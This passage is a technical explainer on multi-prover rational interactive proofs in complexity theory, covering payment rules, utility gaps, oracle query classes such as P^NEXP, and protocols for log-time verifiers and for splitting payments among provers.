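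Making "no" pay almost as much as "yes" doesn't help either. If "no" earned 0.9, the honest total would be 2.8 and the dishonest one 2.9. The team would gain less on each later question, but the false "no" would also cost it less.

The verifier can solve the problem by asking about every map that might come up, which in the original example means all five. An honest team would earn 3.5 before averaging. A team that lied about A would earn at most 3.33, since it gets the questions about D and E either way. After averaging, the lie costs the team at least 1/30 of a unit.

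However, the list of possible questions can grow quickly. If each answer may change the next question, two adaptive queries can lead to three different questions, and q can lead to 2^q − 1. A program with ten adaptive queries might need a list of 1,023 questions. With 100 queries, the list could have more than 10³⁰ entries, too many for a polynomial-time verifier to write down.

### How many adaptive queries a team can handle

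If the number of adaptive queries is constant, so is the number of possible questions, and the team can still answer them all with a constant gap. If the number of adaptive queries is proportional to log n, the number of possible questions is polynomial, and a polynomial gap is enough. For example, 2 log₂ n adaptive queries lead to fewer than n² possible questions.

A polynomial gap gives nothing beyond this, because non-adaptive queries to a NEXP oracle are exactly as powerful as logarithmically many adaptive ones. *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* (2024) states this as

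P^||NEXP = P^NEXP[log],

where the class on the right allows a number of adaptive queries proportional to log n. The corresponding result for NP oracles dates from around 1990, and *Oracle complexity classes and local measurements on physical Hamiltonians* (2019) outlines the proof. To replace adaptive queries with non-adaptive ones, the computer simulates the program under every possible sequence of answers and asks all the questions that turn up.

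To go the other way, the computer can replace, for example, 1,000 non-adaptive queries with eleven adaptive ones. It first uses binary search to find out how many of the 1,000 have the answer yes. "Do at least 500 have the answer yes?" is a NEXP question, since 500 separate proofs make up a proof of it. Ten such questions are enough to find the exact number, say 317. The computer then asks whether there are 317 queries with provable yes-answers such that the program outputs "yes" when it treats all the others as noes. Only one set of 317 queries has provable yes-answers, so the program must be running on the right answers.

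The intervals in Chen and colleagues' proof allow the same saving. For α = 4, a computer that can choose each question based on earlier answers could ask whether any plan earns at least 0, then at least 1/2 or −1/2, and so on. After four questions it would know which of the 16 intervals contains the best plan's earnings, and a fifth would give it the answer bit.

*Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* also shows that a fixed number of rounds of non-adaptive queries lets the computer settle no more problems than a single round does. The computer could send the oracle one long list of queries, use the answers to choose a second list, and still settle only problems in P^||NEXP. By Chen and colleagues' theorem, a team can settle all of those problems with a polynomial gap.

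The limit matters for problems that require a long chain of questions. Suppose a map with 2ⁿ countries has no valid colouring, and the verifier wants to know whether the smallest number of countries that must be left blank so the rest can be coloured is odd. "Is it enough to leave k countries blank?" is a NEXP question for each k, so a computer can find the smallest number by binary search with about n adaptive queries. A list of every question that might come up in the search would have about 2ⁿ entries.

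### Making later questions worth less

Another way to deal with a long chain is to pay less for each question than for the one before, as Azar and Micali did with a single prover. How quickly the payments have to shrink depends on what a lie costs in this protocol. A lie about a question at full pay costs at least 1/6. An honest team earns at least half the maximum for every question, so the most a lie can gain on any later question is half of that question's maximum. If the verifier multiplies the payment by r each time, all the gains on later questions together come to less than

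(1/2)(r + r² + r³ + …) = r / (2(1 − r)).

This is smaller than 1/6 whenever r is below 1/4. The temptation then disappears, however many questions follow.

With r = 1/5, for example, the three questions about the maps are worth up to 1, 0.2 and 0.04. An honest team earns half of each, or 0.62 in total. A team that lies about map A earns at most 1/3 + 0.2 + 0.04, or about 0.573. Lying no longer earns the team more than honesty, even though the verifier still chooses its later questions based on the answers.

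The last questions in a chain are worth very little. The tenth is worth at most 1/5⁹, about one two-millionth of a unit, and a false "yes" there may cost the team only a sixth of that, which is less than 10⁻⁷. If the final output depends on the tenth answer, this loss is all that deters the team from giving the verifier a wrong result. The payments can also add up to as much as 1.25, so the verifier has to scale them all down slightly to stay within a budget of 1, which makes the loss even smaller.

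If the verifier repeats each classical proof until a false "yes" almost never passes, every lie costs the team nearly 1/2 at full pay. The payment for each question can then be just under 1/2 of the one before, instead of 1/4. A lie about the tenth question would cost about a thousandth of a unit. With a hundred questions, as in the problem of the blank countries when n is 100, a lie about the last one would cost about 10⁻³⁰ of a unit.

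Shrinking payments give a polynomial gap when the number of adaptive queries is proportional to log n. For example, if each query multiplies the payments by 1/5, they fall to about 1/n^2.3 after log₂ n queries. When the number of queries is proportional to n, the gap is exponential.

*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* calls this kind of scaling "difficult and somewhat artificial" and avoids it by paying each prover separately. When the provers share one payment, there may be no better option. The interval argument applies to every payment rule, so if some rule gave a polynomial gap for every polynomial-length chain of adaptive queries, then P^NEXP, the class of problems such chains can solve, would equal P^||NEXP, which nobody has proved.

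## What can a team prove if even the smallest loss of pay matters to it?

If the provers care about every loss of pay, however small, the verifier can spread its budget over exponentially many questions. It doesn't have time to write them all down, but it can pick one at random and pay the team according to the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that such teams can settle exactly the problems in EXP^||NP:

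MRIP = EXP^||NP,

where MRIP is the class of all problems that have MRIP protocols, whatever their gap. The problem of the blank countries is in this class. To find out whether the smallest number of countries that must stay blank is odd, an exponential-time computer can list the question "Is it enough to leave k countries blank?" for every k up to 2ⁿ, and get all the answers at once.

The protocol for EXP^||NP builds on a simpler one for EXP, in which the team carries out an exponentially long computation and the verifier checks a single step.

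### Checking a huge circuit one gate at a time

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. The input gates output the bits of the input x. An AND gate outputs 1 if both gates that feed it output 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one does, and a NOT gate reverses the bit it receives. The last gate's output is the circuit's answer.

For every problem in EXP, there are circuits of exponential size that solve it and have a very regular layout. A polynomial-time computer can work out how many gates there are, what type gate 9 is, and whether a given wire leads into or out of it. It can't work out what gate 9 outputs, because that may depend on exponentially many other gates. The verifier therefore gets the outputs from the team:

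1. The first prover sends the answer bit.
2. The verifier picks a gate at random. It asks the first prover for the gate's type, the gates and wires that feed it, and the outputs of all these gates.
3. When the first prover has replied, the verifier picks one of the gates he named, or the original gate, and asks the second prover for its output.
4. The verifier pays 1 if everything is in order and 0 if anything is wrong.

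The gate's type and wiring must be right, and the two provers must agree. An input gate must match x, the last gate must match the answer bit, and any other gate must have the output that follows from the gates that feed it. The first prover has to name the wires that lead into a gate because the verifier would have to search through exponentially many wires to find them itself. The verifier can easily check a wire once it is named, such as one from gate 5 to gate 9.

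The second prover hears only one question, so his answers again form a fixed table, with one output for each gate. If the table is right about the input gates and follows the logic at every other gate, it must be right about the last gate too. A team with the wrong answer bit must therefore make a mistake at one or more gates.

The smallest interesting circuit has two input gates, both with the value 1, and an AND gate. The right answer is 1, and an honest team always earns 1. A team that wants to claim the answer is 0 has several ways of going about it:

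| How the team defends the answer 0 | When the verifier notices | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both provers report the true inputs and say that the AND gate outputs 0 | It picks the AND gate | 2/3 |
| Both provers say that the first input is 0 | It picks the first input gate | 2/3 |
| The first prover misreports the first input, but only if asked about the AND gate, and the second prover reports the true inputs | It picks the AND gate, then asks the second prover about the first input | 8/9 |

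In the last case, the verifier picks the AND gate with probability 1/3 and then asks the second prover about the misreported input with probability 1/3, so it notices the lie with probability 1/9. No lie in this circuit is less likely to be noticed. In a circuit with g gates, every lie leaves at least one gate where the verifier would notice something wrong with probability at least 1/3, and the verifier picks that gate with probability 1/g. The team therefore loses at least 1/(3g).

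For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The real loss can't be much larger, because the team can compute the circuit correctly and lie only about the last gate. No other gate depends on that one, so the team runs a risk only if the verifier picks it, and the lie costs the team at most 1/g.

To make a lie about a circuit of this size cost a team at least one cent, the verifier would have to pay an honest team about $33 billion. It could instead pay an honest team nothing and fine a team $33 billion if it failed a check, but then it would need provers who could pay the fine.

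For problems in EXP, the verifier can do better by using the constant-gap protocol, which applies because EXP lies inside NEXP. In that protocol, every lie lowers the team's pay by at least 1/6. It contains a classical proof whose polynomials spread a single fault over almost the whole table, while in the circuit protocol the fault stays at one gate. But the verifier can extend the circuit protocol to programs that make exponentially many oracle queries, which is how Chen and colleagues use it.

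### Adding gates that answer NEXP questions

Chen and colleagues first consider an exponential-time computer with a NEXP oracle. It may ask exponentially many questions, but it has to fix them all in advance, and each may have only polynomial length. They turn its program into a circuit with three levels:

- The first level consists of ordinary gates that compute the list of questions from x. Each question is p bits long.
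- The second level has one NEXP gate for each question. The gate takes in the p bits and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
- The third level consists of ordinary gates that compute the final output from x and the answers.

For the blank countries, the first level would write out the question for each k. The third level would find the smallest k for which the answer is yes and output 1 if that k is odd.

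The verifier again picks a random gate, from any level, and checks the first prover's report against the second prover's table. If it has picked a NEXP gate, it also puts the question to a third and a fourth prover, using the constant-gap protocol for NEXP. Let R* be the payment in that protocol (1/2 for "no", 1 or 0 for "yes"). The team then gets the following:

| What the verifier finds | Payment to the team |
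|---|---|
| The first prover is wrong about the gate's type or wiring, or the second prover contradicts him | −1 |
| An ordinary gate passes its check | 1/(p + 1) |
| An ordinary gate fails its check | −1/(p + 1) |
| At a NEXP gate, the third and fourth provers confirm the first prover's answer | 2R*/(p + 1) |
| At a NEXP gate, they contradict it, or the bits don't form a proper question | −2/(p + 1) |

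An honest team therefore earns 1/(p + 1) if the verifier picks an ordinary gate or a NEXP gate whose answer is no, and 2/(p + 1) if it picks a NEXP gate whose answer is yes.

Since a yes pays twice as much as a no, the team wants as many questions as possible to have the answer yes. Suppose leaving five countries blank isn't enough, but leaving fifty blank is. The team could tamper with the first level so that the question about five countries becomes one about fifty. If the verifier picked the NEXP gate for that question, the team would earn 2/(p + 1) instead of 1/(p + 1).

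But to change the question, the team has to give a false output for some ordinary gate in the first level. If the verifier picks that gate, the team gets −1/(p + 1) instead of 1/(p + 1). The verifier is equally likely to pick either gate, so the team risks losing 2/(p + 1) to gain at most 1/(p + 1).

This calculation would go wrong if a single false output could change a thousand questions at once. Each question therefore has its own first-level gates, with copies of any that several questions would otherwise share. Changing a thousand questions then takes at least a thousand false outputs. The copying can make the circuit exponentially larger, but the verifier can still look up its layout in polynomial time.

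The team could also try the trick that worked best in the small circuit, where the first prover lies only when the verifier asks about a particular gate. Suppose he leaves the first level alone, but changes one bit of a question when the verifier picks its NEXP gate. The verifier then asks the second prover about one of p + 1 outputs, the p bits of the question and the answer, so it may notice the change with a probability of only 1/(p + 1). This is why the other payments have to be so much smaller than the fine of 1. With p = 9, the trick earns at most

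(1/10)(−1) + (9/10)(2/10) = 0.08,

while an honest team earns at least 0.1. If the verifier paid 1/2 for a no and 1 for a yes, without dividing by anything, the trick could earn 0.8 at a gate where honesty earned 0.5.

At an ordinary gate, the verifier notices such a change with probability at least 1/3, so the team expects at most −1/3 + (2/3)/(p + 1). For p = 5 this is −2/9, which is worse than the −1/6 it would get by letting the gate fail its check. Hiding a false output therefore costs more than admitting to it. (With p = 4, the two would cost the same, and Chen and colleagues assume that p is at least 5.)

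The team therefore earns the most by computing the questions correctly. Once it does, a false answer to any of them can only lower its pay, as in the constant-gap protocol. The third level consists of ordinary gates, which the team must also compute correctly, so the answer bit is correct too.

Azar and Micali had used circuits in a similar way for a single prover. Chen and colleagues point out that applying the same technique directly to this problem would require exponentially many messages. Cross-checking with a second prover lets the verifier test only one gate.

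### Why a team cannot settle anything harder

To show that no MRIP protocol can settle a harder problem, Chen and colleagues reuse the argument that links the gap to the number of queries, but with much narrower intervals. The computer again finds the highest interval of payments that contains a plan, then checks whether that interval contains a plan with answer bit 1. This time the protocol doesn't come with a gap that sets the width of the intervals, so the computer calculates the width from the verifier's running time.

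Suppose the verifier flips ten coins and pays in whole cents, up to a dollar in either direction. There are 1,024 equally likely results, so every expected payment is a multiple of 1/1,024 of a cent. If the computer makes each interval half that long, there are about 410,000 intervals, and no two different expected payments fall into the same one. All the plans in the highest occupied interval therefore earn the same amount. They are all best plans, so by the definition of an MRIP protocol they all have the right answer bit.

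A verifier that flips 100 coins may need more than 10³⁰ intervals, but the number is never more than exponential, so an exponential-time computer can ask its two questions about each interval. The questions are short and the computer can fix them all in advance, so its program fits the three-level circuit.

So far the oracle has been a NEXP oracle that takes short questions, while the theorem has an NP oracle that takes long ones. Theorists convert one to the other by padding the question with meaningless symbols to make it longer. Suppose it takes 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, to check a proof for a 30-bit question. That is too many for an NP oracle, which has to check proofs in time polynomial in the length of the question. But if the computer adds a billion ones to the end of the question, the number of steps is about equal to the question's length, so an NP oracle can answer it. An exponential-time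 computer has time to write all those ones.

In the other direction, a computer with a list of exponentially long questions for an NP oracle can ask a NEXP oracle short questions instead, such as "Is the answer to question 17 on the list for x yes?" To check a proof that the answer is yes, a machine with exponential time runs the original program on x until it produces question 17, then checks the proof for that question.

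This works only because the list of questions is fixed in advance. If question 17 depended on the answers to the first sixteen, x and the number 17 wouldn't be enough to reconstruct it. According to *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, nobody knows whether the two kinds of oracle are still equivalent when the computer can choose its questions adaptively.

### The same problems, settled by a chain of questions

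EXP^||NP turns out to be the same class as P^NEXP, the problems that a polynomial-time computer can solve with a chain of adaptive NEXP queries. *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* lists this among several equalities that theorists have proved since the late 1980s. It follows that

MRIP = P^NEXP.

An exponential-time computer doesn't need the chain. If each question in the chain has at most 100 bits, there are only about 2¹⁰¹ possible questions. The computer can send them all to the oracle at once, then run the program and look up each answer as needed. Padding turns the NEXP oracle into an NP oracle.

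In the other direction, a polynomial-time computer has to replace an exponentially long list of questions with a short chain. It can do this by counting the yes answers, as in the reduction of 1,000 non-adaptive queries to eleven adaptive ones. For example, suppose a short program describes 2ⁿ pairs of maps, and the computer has to decide whether there is a pair in which the first map has a valid three-colouring and the second doesn't.

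Say there are eight pairs. The computer first finds how many of the eight second maps have valid colourings. It can ask whether at least four of them do, which is a NEXP question because four valid colourings prove that the answer is yes. With at most four such questions, the computer finds the exact number, say five. Its last question is whether there are valid colourings of five of the second maps and of a first map whose partner is not among those five.

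A proof of this consists of six colourings, five of them of second maps. Only five of the second maps have a colouring, so the partner that the proof leaves out has none, although no colouring in the proof shows this directly.

The same method works for any program with an exponentially long list of NEXP questions. The computer counts the yeses, then asks one more NEXP question to get the program's output. The proof may contain exponentially many shorter proofs, each exponentially long, but its total length is still exponential. If the list has 2¹⁰⁰ questions, the computer needs at most 101 NEXP questions to count the yeses and one more to find the output.

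The problem about pairs of maps is typical of what a paid team can settle. It belongs to NP^NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time computer can check with a NEXP oracle. The short proof is the number of the right pair, and the computer checks it by querying the oracle about the two maps. *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* shows that every problem in NP^NEXP has a similar form, which is to decide whether there is a short string for which one kind of long proof exists and another kind doesn't.

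Hemachandra used a counting argument in the 1980s to prove that NP^NEXP equals P^NEXP. This means that guessing adds no power to a computer with a NEXP oracle, because the computer can leave the guessing to the oracle. The result surprised other theorists, since one might expect a computer that can guess the right answer to be more powerful than one that has to find it. Nobody has shown that guessing is useless for computers without an oracle, and a proof of that would mean that P equals NP.

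A team that cares only about losses of at least a polynomial fraction of the budget can settle the problems in P^||NEXP, while a team that cares about every loss can settle those in P^NEXP. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, so the extra sensitivity may gain nothing. If they do differ, there are problems that a team can settle only if some lies cost it less than any polynomial fraction of the budget.

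### From four provers to two, and from five rounds to three

The circuit protocol uses four provers. It also takes several rounds, because the verifier can't question the second prover until the first has named the gates that feed into the gate the verifier picked. Chen and colleagues show that two provers and three rounds are enough for any problem in MRIP. In the 2016 conference version of their paper, they needed five rounds.

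In both versions, the first prover plays the parts of all the provers in the original protocol. The verifier sends him all the coin flips that the original verifier would have used, and he sends back a complete record of the conversation. He could tailor this record to the coin flips, which the original provers never saw. The verifier therefore asks the second prover what one of the original provers would have said at some point in the conversation, given only the messages that the original prover had seen by then. Since the second prover doesn't know the coin flips, his answers amount to a plan for the original protocol, which the first prover has to follow.

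To ask the second prover this question, the verifier would normally need to have the record first, which is why the earlier protocol took five rounds. In the new one, it doesn't wait:

1. The first prover sends the opening messages of all the original provers, including the answer bit.
2. The verifier sends the coin flips to the first prover. At the same time, it picks one of the original provers and a later round, makes up a random string of the right length, and sends these to the second prover.
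3. The first prover sends the rest of the record. The second prover says what the chosen prover would send in that round if the random string contained all his messages so far.

The verifier then compares the random string with the record. If they differ, it can't use the second prover's answer and pays 0. If they match, it checks that answer against the record. It fines the team 1 if the answer disagrees with the record, and otherwise pays the team a tiny fraction of what it would have earned in the original protocol.

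If these messages total 20 bits, the string matches them about once in a million conversations. At 100 bits, the chance is below 10⁻³⁰. But the second prover can't tell whether his string matches, so he has to answer as if it does.

The reward has to be tiny because some strings are much easier to match than others. The string is longer when the verifier picks a later round, and long strings hardly ever match. With a large reward, the first prover could falsify only the late messages to make the record look more valuable. The team would then collect the extra money whenever a short string matched and pay a fine only when a long one did.

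To prevent this, the verifier divides the original payment by the number of provers times 2ᵇ, where b is the number of bits that each prover exchanges in the whole conversation. Even the rarest fine then outweighs anything the team could gain. Once the two provers agree on every record, their expected payment is a fixed multiple of the original expected payment, so the plan that earned the most in the original protocol still earns the most.

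This multiplication makes any gap in the original protocol tiny. Even if lying used to cost the team a sixth of the budget, with b = 100 the largest possible reward is now less than 10⁻³⁰, and the verifier pays it only when a random string happens to match. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* adapts this protocol for provers who are paid separately, and says of that version that exponential gaps don't lead to meaningful protocols. In 2018, Chen and colleagues described relying on such small differences, sometimes only a fraction of a cent, as one of two main barriers to using rational proofs in practice.

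The equality with P^NEXP suggests another protocol with two provers and three rounds, in which the verifier's questions are relevant. Every problem in MRIP can be solved with a chain of NEXP questions, and a team can handle such a chain if the verifier pays sufficiently less for each question than for the one before. The provers can work out the whole chain themselves, so the first prover can again send all the answers in the first round. The verifier runs its program with those answers to find which questions they answer, then checks every "yes" at the same time.

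The gap is still exponential, because the team can choose where to lie. In the problem of the blank countries, the last step of the binary search decides between two neighbouring numbers, one odd and one even. A team that lies only at that step can mislead the verifier and lose almost no pay.

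## Does a second prover help a verifier that can read only a little?

So far the verifier has had polynomial time, which is enough to read the whole input and do much more work. Someone who pays others to compute may not have that much time. Chen and colleagues (2018) study a verifier whose running time is proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so this verifier can't read the whole input. It can read any single bit of the input or of a prover's message without reading the bits before it.

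A second prover lets this verifier settle harder problems if all messages have to be short, but adds nothing if one prover may send a message of polynomial length. The earlier protocols used the second prover to hold the team to a fixed table of answers. A long message can serve the same purpose, because the prover can't change it once he has sent it.

### When the messages are short

Azar had already shown that a single prover and such a verifier, exchanging about log n bits over a constant number of rounds, can settle exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, provided the layout is regular enough to look up quickly. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. Dividing whole numbers is a problem in this class.

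For a circuit with one gate, Azar's protocol for counting the 1s in the input is enough. With more layers, the inputs to the last gate are other gates, so Arthur picks one, asks Merlin how many of its inputs are 1, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input. Arthur pays much less for the higher gates, so that Merlin can't gain by lying about a lower one. The budget needed to make every lie cost $1,000 therefore grows like n²ᵈ for d layers, and n²ᵈ is 10¹² for n = 100 and three layers.

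Extra provers don't help if the total number of bits exchanged is constant. Suppose two provers and the verifier exchange at most five bits. Each prover's table of replies has at most 63 rows. A single prover could send both tables before the verifier asks anything, and the verifier could look up the replies itself. Each pair of tables would earn the same as before, so the pairs that earn the most would still give the right answer.

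Chen and colleagues prove a limit on such protocols by building a circuit with one block for each possible plan. Each block adds up what its plan would earn over all the verifier's coin flips, and the circuit picks the block with the largest sum. The number of plans is constant and the number of coin-flip outcomes is polynomial, so the circuit fits in uniform TC⁰.

They state that several provers with a constant number of bits and rounds can settle exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰. To support the claim that these provers can settle all of uniform TC⁰, they cite the single-prover results, but those allow about log n bits. A constant number of bits is too few to report a count or to tell Merlin which gate Arthur has picked, so this half of the theorem needs a further argument.

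### A long message or a second prover

A single prover who may send a message of polynomial length can settle much more. Azar shows that such a prover and a log-time verifier can settle exactly the problems in P^||NP, which are those a polynomial-time computer can solve with non-adaptive queries to an NP oracle. One example is deciding whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has an odd number of members.

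A very small map shows how this works. It has four countries, each bordering the other three, which makes six borders. Three colours are not enough, and the best colouring gets five borders right. The prover sends the answer bit, a colour for each country (two bits each) and the number a of borders that his colouring gets right (three bits), for a total of 12 bits. The verifier picks a random border and reads the answer bit, a and the colours on either side, for a total of 8 bits. It pays nothing if the answer bit contradicts a. Otherwise, it sets p = a/6 and pays

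- (1 + 2p − p²)/2 if the two colours differ;
- (1 − p²)/2 if they are the same.

Azar's protocol for a similar problem uses two random checks with separate payments, but this relative of Brier's rule needs only one. If the colouring gets a fraction d of the borders right, the average payment is

(1 + d² − (p − d)²)/2,

so the prover does best by choosing the best colouring and reporting its count honestly. (Squaring p takes slightly too long for a log-time verifier. Azar gets around this by replacing the square with a random quantity that has the same average.)

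Now suppose that 12 bits are too many to send. Chen and colleagues show how two provers can replace the long message:

1. The first prover sends the answer bit.
2. The verifier flips its coins and sends them to the first prover, who can now tell which border it has picked.
3. The first prover sends only the bits that the verifier would have read, 8 in this case.
4. The verifier picks a random position in the long message, from 1 to 12, and asks the second prover for that bit.
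5. If the verifier didn't need that bit, it pays 0. If it did and the provers disagree, it fines the team 1. If they agree, it pays the original amount divided by twice the length of the long message, or 24.

| What the provers do | Average pay, one prover | Average pay, two provers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.8472 | 0.0235 |
| Claim that three colours are enough, but stick to one colouring | 0.8333 | 0.0231 |
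| Make the same claim, and change one bit if the verifier picks the bad border | impossible | 0.0133 |

A single prover who has already sent his whole colouring cannot use the trick in the last row. If he sent only the bits the verifier asked for, the trick would earn him the maximum of 1 every time. The second prover makes the trick unprofitable by catching the changed bit with probability 1/12.

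For a map with four countries, the two-prover version takes 17 bits, while the long message takes 12. But for a map with 1,000 countries and 2,500 borders, the long message takes 2,013 bits, while the two provers and the verifier exchange only 42.

The drawback is a much smaller penalty for lying. With 2,500 borders, a lie may cost a single prover only 8 × 10⁻⁸ of a unit. In the two-prover version, the verifier needs only 17 of the 2,013 bits, so it usually pays nothing, and otherwise it pays 1/4,026 of the original amount. The lie then costs less than 2 × 10⁻¹³ of a unit. To make a lie cost one cent, the verifier would need a budget of $125,000 with one prover, but with two it would have to set the fine for a contradiction at about $60 billion. Both gaps are polynomial, which is all the theorem guarantees.

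The verifier could avoid most of this loss by asking the second prover only about bits it needs, as in the protocol for Oracle-3SAT. It would notice a contradiction with probability at least 1/17, so it could divide the payments by 34 instead of 4,026. The lie would then cost about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

This change would also fix another problem. In Chen and colleagues' version, the team is more likely to earn something when the verifier needs more bits. In the map protocol the verifier always needs the same number, but in other protocols the team might gain by steering it towards conversations where it needs more.

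The construction works for any rational proof, even one with many provers and rounds. In that case, the verifier also sends the second prover the messages that one of the original provers would have received. If the original verifier takes T steps and the original messages have C bits, the new protocol needs two provers and five rounds, and its time and communication are proportional to T + log C.

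Even with several provers and polynomially long messages, a log-time verifier can't settle anything outside P^||NP. Two provers with short messages could settle any problem that such a verifier can, by the construction. Their plan is a table of polynomial size, short enough to serve as a proof for an NP oracle, so the interval argument applies. The verifier flips so few coins that two different expected payments differ by at least one over some polynomial, so polynomially many intervals are enough. For the same reason, every log-time protocol has at least a polynomial gap.

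When messages must be short, a second prover therefore extends what the verifier can determine from uniform TC⁰ to P^||NP. Most theorists believe this is a large step, but nobody has proved that uniform TC⁰ differs even from NP.

### Reading everything but remembering little

A verifier that reads only a few bits can rarely make a lie reduce the provers' payment by much. If the question is whether an odd number of a million bits are 1, changing any one bit changes the right answer, and a verifier that reads twenty bits will probably miss the change. Chen and colleagues note that all existing log-time rational proofs have only polynomial gaps.

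Rational proofs can impose larger penalties with a verifier that runs in polynomial time but has only about log n bits of memory and flips about log n coins. A single prover sends this verifier one message of polynomial length. For any easily computed gap γ(n) that grows no faster than a polynomial, these proofs can settle exactly the problems in P^||NP[γ(n)], the class where a polynomial-time computer makes at most a constant times γ(n) parallel NP queries.

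The protocol is the same as the one for several huge maps, including the payments and penalties, but with NP in place of NEXP. The prover sends all his answers at once, with a proof attached to each yes. To check the proofs with so little memory, the verifier uses a classical proof system by Condon and Ladner.

The protocol has no use for a second prover, since the prover sends everything before he learns anything about the verifier's coin flips. These are the classes as Chen and colleagues state them, together with Azar's results for one prover:

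| Verifier | Provers | Bits exchanged | Utility gap | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log time | one | O(log n) | polynomial | uniform TC⁰ |
| Log time | several | O(1) | polynomial | uniform TC⁰ |
| Log time | one | polynomial | polynomial | P^\|\|NP |
| Log time | two or more | O(log n) | polynomial | P^\|\|NP |
| Log time | two or more | polynomial | polynomial | P^\|\|NP |
| Log memory and coin flips, one round | one | polynomial | γ(n) | P^\|\|NP[γ(n)] |

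### Taking the greed out

All these protocols assume that the provers want money. To see how much they depend on it, one can ask what happens if the verifier stops paying and simply accepts or rejects. Chen and colleagues give a condition under which this produces a classical proof. Let u\*(x) be the most that the provers can earn on average on input x, with payments between 0 and 1. The condition is that, for inputs of length n,

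lowest u\*(x) when the answer is yes > highest u\*(x) when the answer is no + 1/γ(n),

for some γ that grows no faster than a polynomial. The verifier then does the following:

1. It runs the rational proof and calculates the payment R, but doesn't pay it.
2. It flips about log₂ γ(n) more coins and accepts with a probability of R, rounded up slightly. It ignores the answer bit. The rounding uses up at most half of the difference between yes and no.
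3. It repeats all this and accepts the claim if the number of acceptances is above a threshold. If honest provers pass reasonably often, about γ(n)² log n repetitions are enough, up to a constant factor.

The simple protocol for a single map meets the condition. An honest "no" earns 1/2, so if the verifier runs the protocol ten times and accepts only when every run ends in acceptance, the chance of accepting a false claim falls to 1/1,024.

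The condition fails for the question of whether exactly two of four maps have valid colourings. Honest provers earn 0.75 if exactly two do, 0.625 if only one does and 0.875 if three do. The payment for yes lies between payments for no, so the verifier can't tell from the payment alone whether the answer is yes.

No payment rule can meet the condition for problems outside NEXP, because a rule that did would give a classical multi-prover proof, and those exist only for problems in NEXP. A verifier that uses a paid team to decide a problem outside NEXP therefore has to rely on the team trying to maximize its payment.

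The log-time protocol for a map with 2,500 borders only just meets the condition. Honest provers earn 1 if three colours are enough and up to 0.9996 if they are not, so without payments a single run would accept a false claim up to 99.96% of the time. Bringing this below 1/3 would take about 2,750 runs, and the verifier would make more checks than the map has borders. With payments, the verifier checks one border but relies on the prover to care about a loss of 8 × 10⁻⁸.

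This comparison is a little unfair to classical proofs. A classical prover can encode the colouring so that the verifier has to read only a few bits, as in the proofs for NEXP. But Azar points out that such verifiers still take time at least proportional to n. They can't skip parts of the input, because a single extra border may make a colourable map uncolourable. Chen and colleagues note that classical proofs with log-time verifiers give a weaker guarantee, which depends on how far the input is from one where the claim is true.

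Greed is therefore what reduces the time from linear to logarithmic. It also lets the verifier accept, after a constant number of rounds, that a map has no valid colouring. A classical verifier can't do this in general, even with polynomial time, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

### Later work

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published improvement on the two-prover results for log-time verifiers, and no multi-prover version of the theorem for verifiers with little memory. The closest later work concerns other kinds of provers. In *Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server*, Takeuchi, Morimae and Tani (2019) consider an ordinary computer that pays to use a quantum one. Their one-server protocols have only exponentially small gaps, but they get a constant gap with two servers that share entangled quantum states and can't communicate.

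Takeuchi and co-authors also show that, under a certain condition, rational and ordinary protocols for this task can be converted into each other. The client can then turn even an exponential gap into a constant one by converting the rational protocol to an ordinary protocol, repeating that, and converting back. However, their client needs polynomial time.

Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, instead limit the prover's computing power. These proofs, called rational arguments, often let the verifier avoid reading the whole input.

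## Does it matter how the team splits its payment?

In a cooperative proof, the verifier decides how much the whole team earns, and Chen and colleagues allow almost any division of the money. One prover may take half while the others split the rest evenly. The provers may set the shares according to how much work each has to do, or the verifier may set them according to each prover's reputation in a marketplace. But everyone must know in advance what fraction of the total each prover will get. These fractions may depend on the input, but not on the messages, the verifier's coin flips or the total payment.

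Chen and colleagues leave the shares out of their protocols because, under this rule, the provers' best plan is the same however the payment is split. The split does affect how much each prover loses when the team lies, which matters if some provers ignore small losses or have to pay for their own computing.

### Why the shares have to be fixed

Let γᵢ be the share of prover i. On any given input, γᵢ is just a number, so if the team follows plan s, his expected pay is

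E[γᵢR] = γᵢ · u(s).

A prover whose share γᵢ of the payment is positive ranks all the plans in the same order as the team does. For example, suppose a map has a valid colouring. In the simple protocol for NEXP, a true "yes" earns the team 1 and a false "no" earns it 1/2. A prover with a 20% share gets 0.2 or 0.1, and one with an 80% share gets 0.8 or 0.4, so both prefer to answer truthfully.

The share can even depend on the right answer, which the input determines. The provers could agree that the first prover gets 10% on maps that have a valid colouring and 90% on maps that don't. On any given map, his share is then the same whatever he says. But letting his share depend on the answer he gives could earn him more for lying. If he got 10% for saying "yes" and 90% for saying "no", then on a map with a valid colouring he would earn 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.45 by lying.

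Coin flips can cause trouble too. In the protocol for four maps, the verifier can save work by picking one map at random and paying only for the team's answer about it. A prover who received the whole payment when the verifier picked map A, and nothing otherwise, would lose nothing if the team lied about the other three maps. (A separate coin flip that affected only the split would do no harm, because on average it would still give each prover a fixed fraction of what the team earns.)

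The rule about the amount paid means that provers have to share fines as well as rewards. In the protocol for Oracle-3SAT, the verifier fines the team 1 if it catches the first prover changing an entry of the team's table. Suppose the best table passes half the checks, and changing one entry can always repair a failed check. If the team claims that its table is perfect and the first prover repairs every failure he sees, the verifier catches him one time in six. The team then loses 1/66 of a unit on average, whereas an honest team earns 0.068. But the cheating team's rewards alone average 0.152, so a prover who shared the rewards but not the fines would want the team to cheat. If some provers can't pay fines, the verifier can remove the fines by raising all the payments equally before the team divides them.

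### Small shares and small losses

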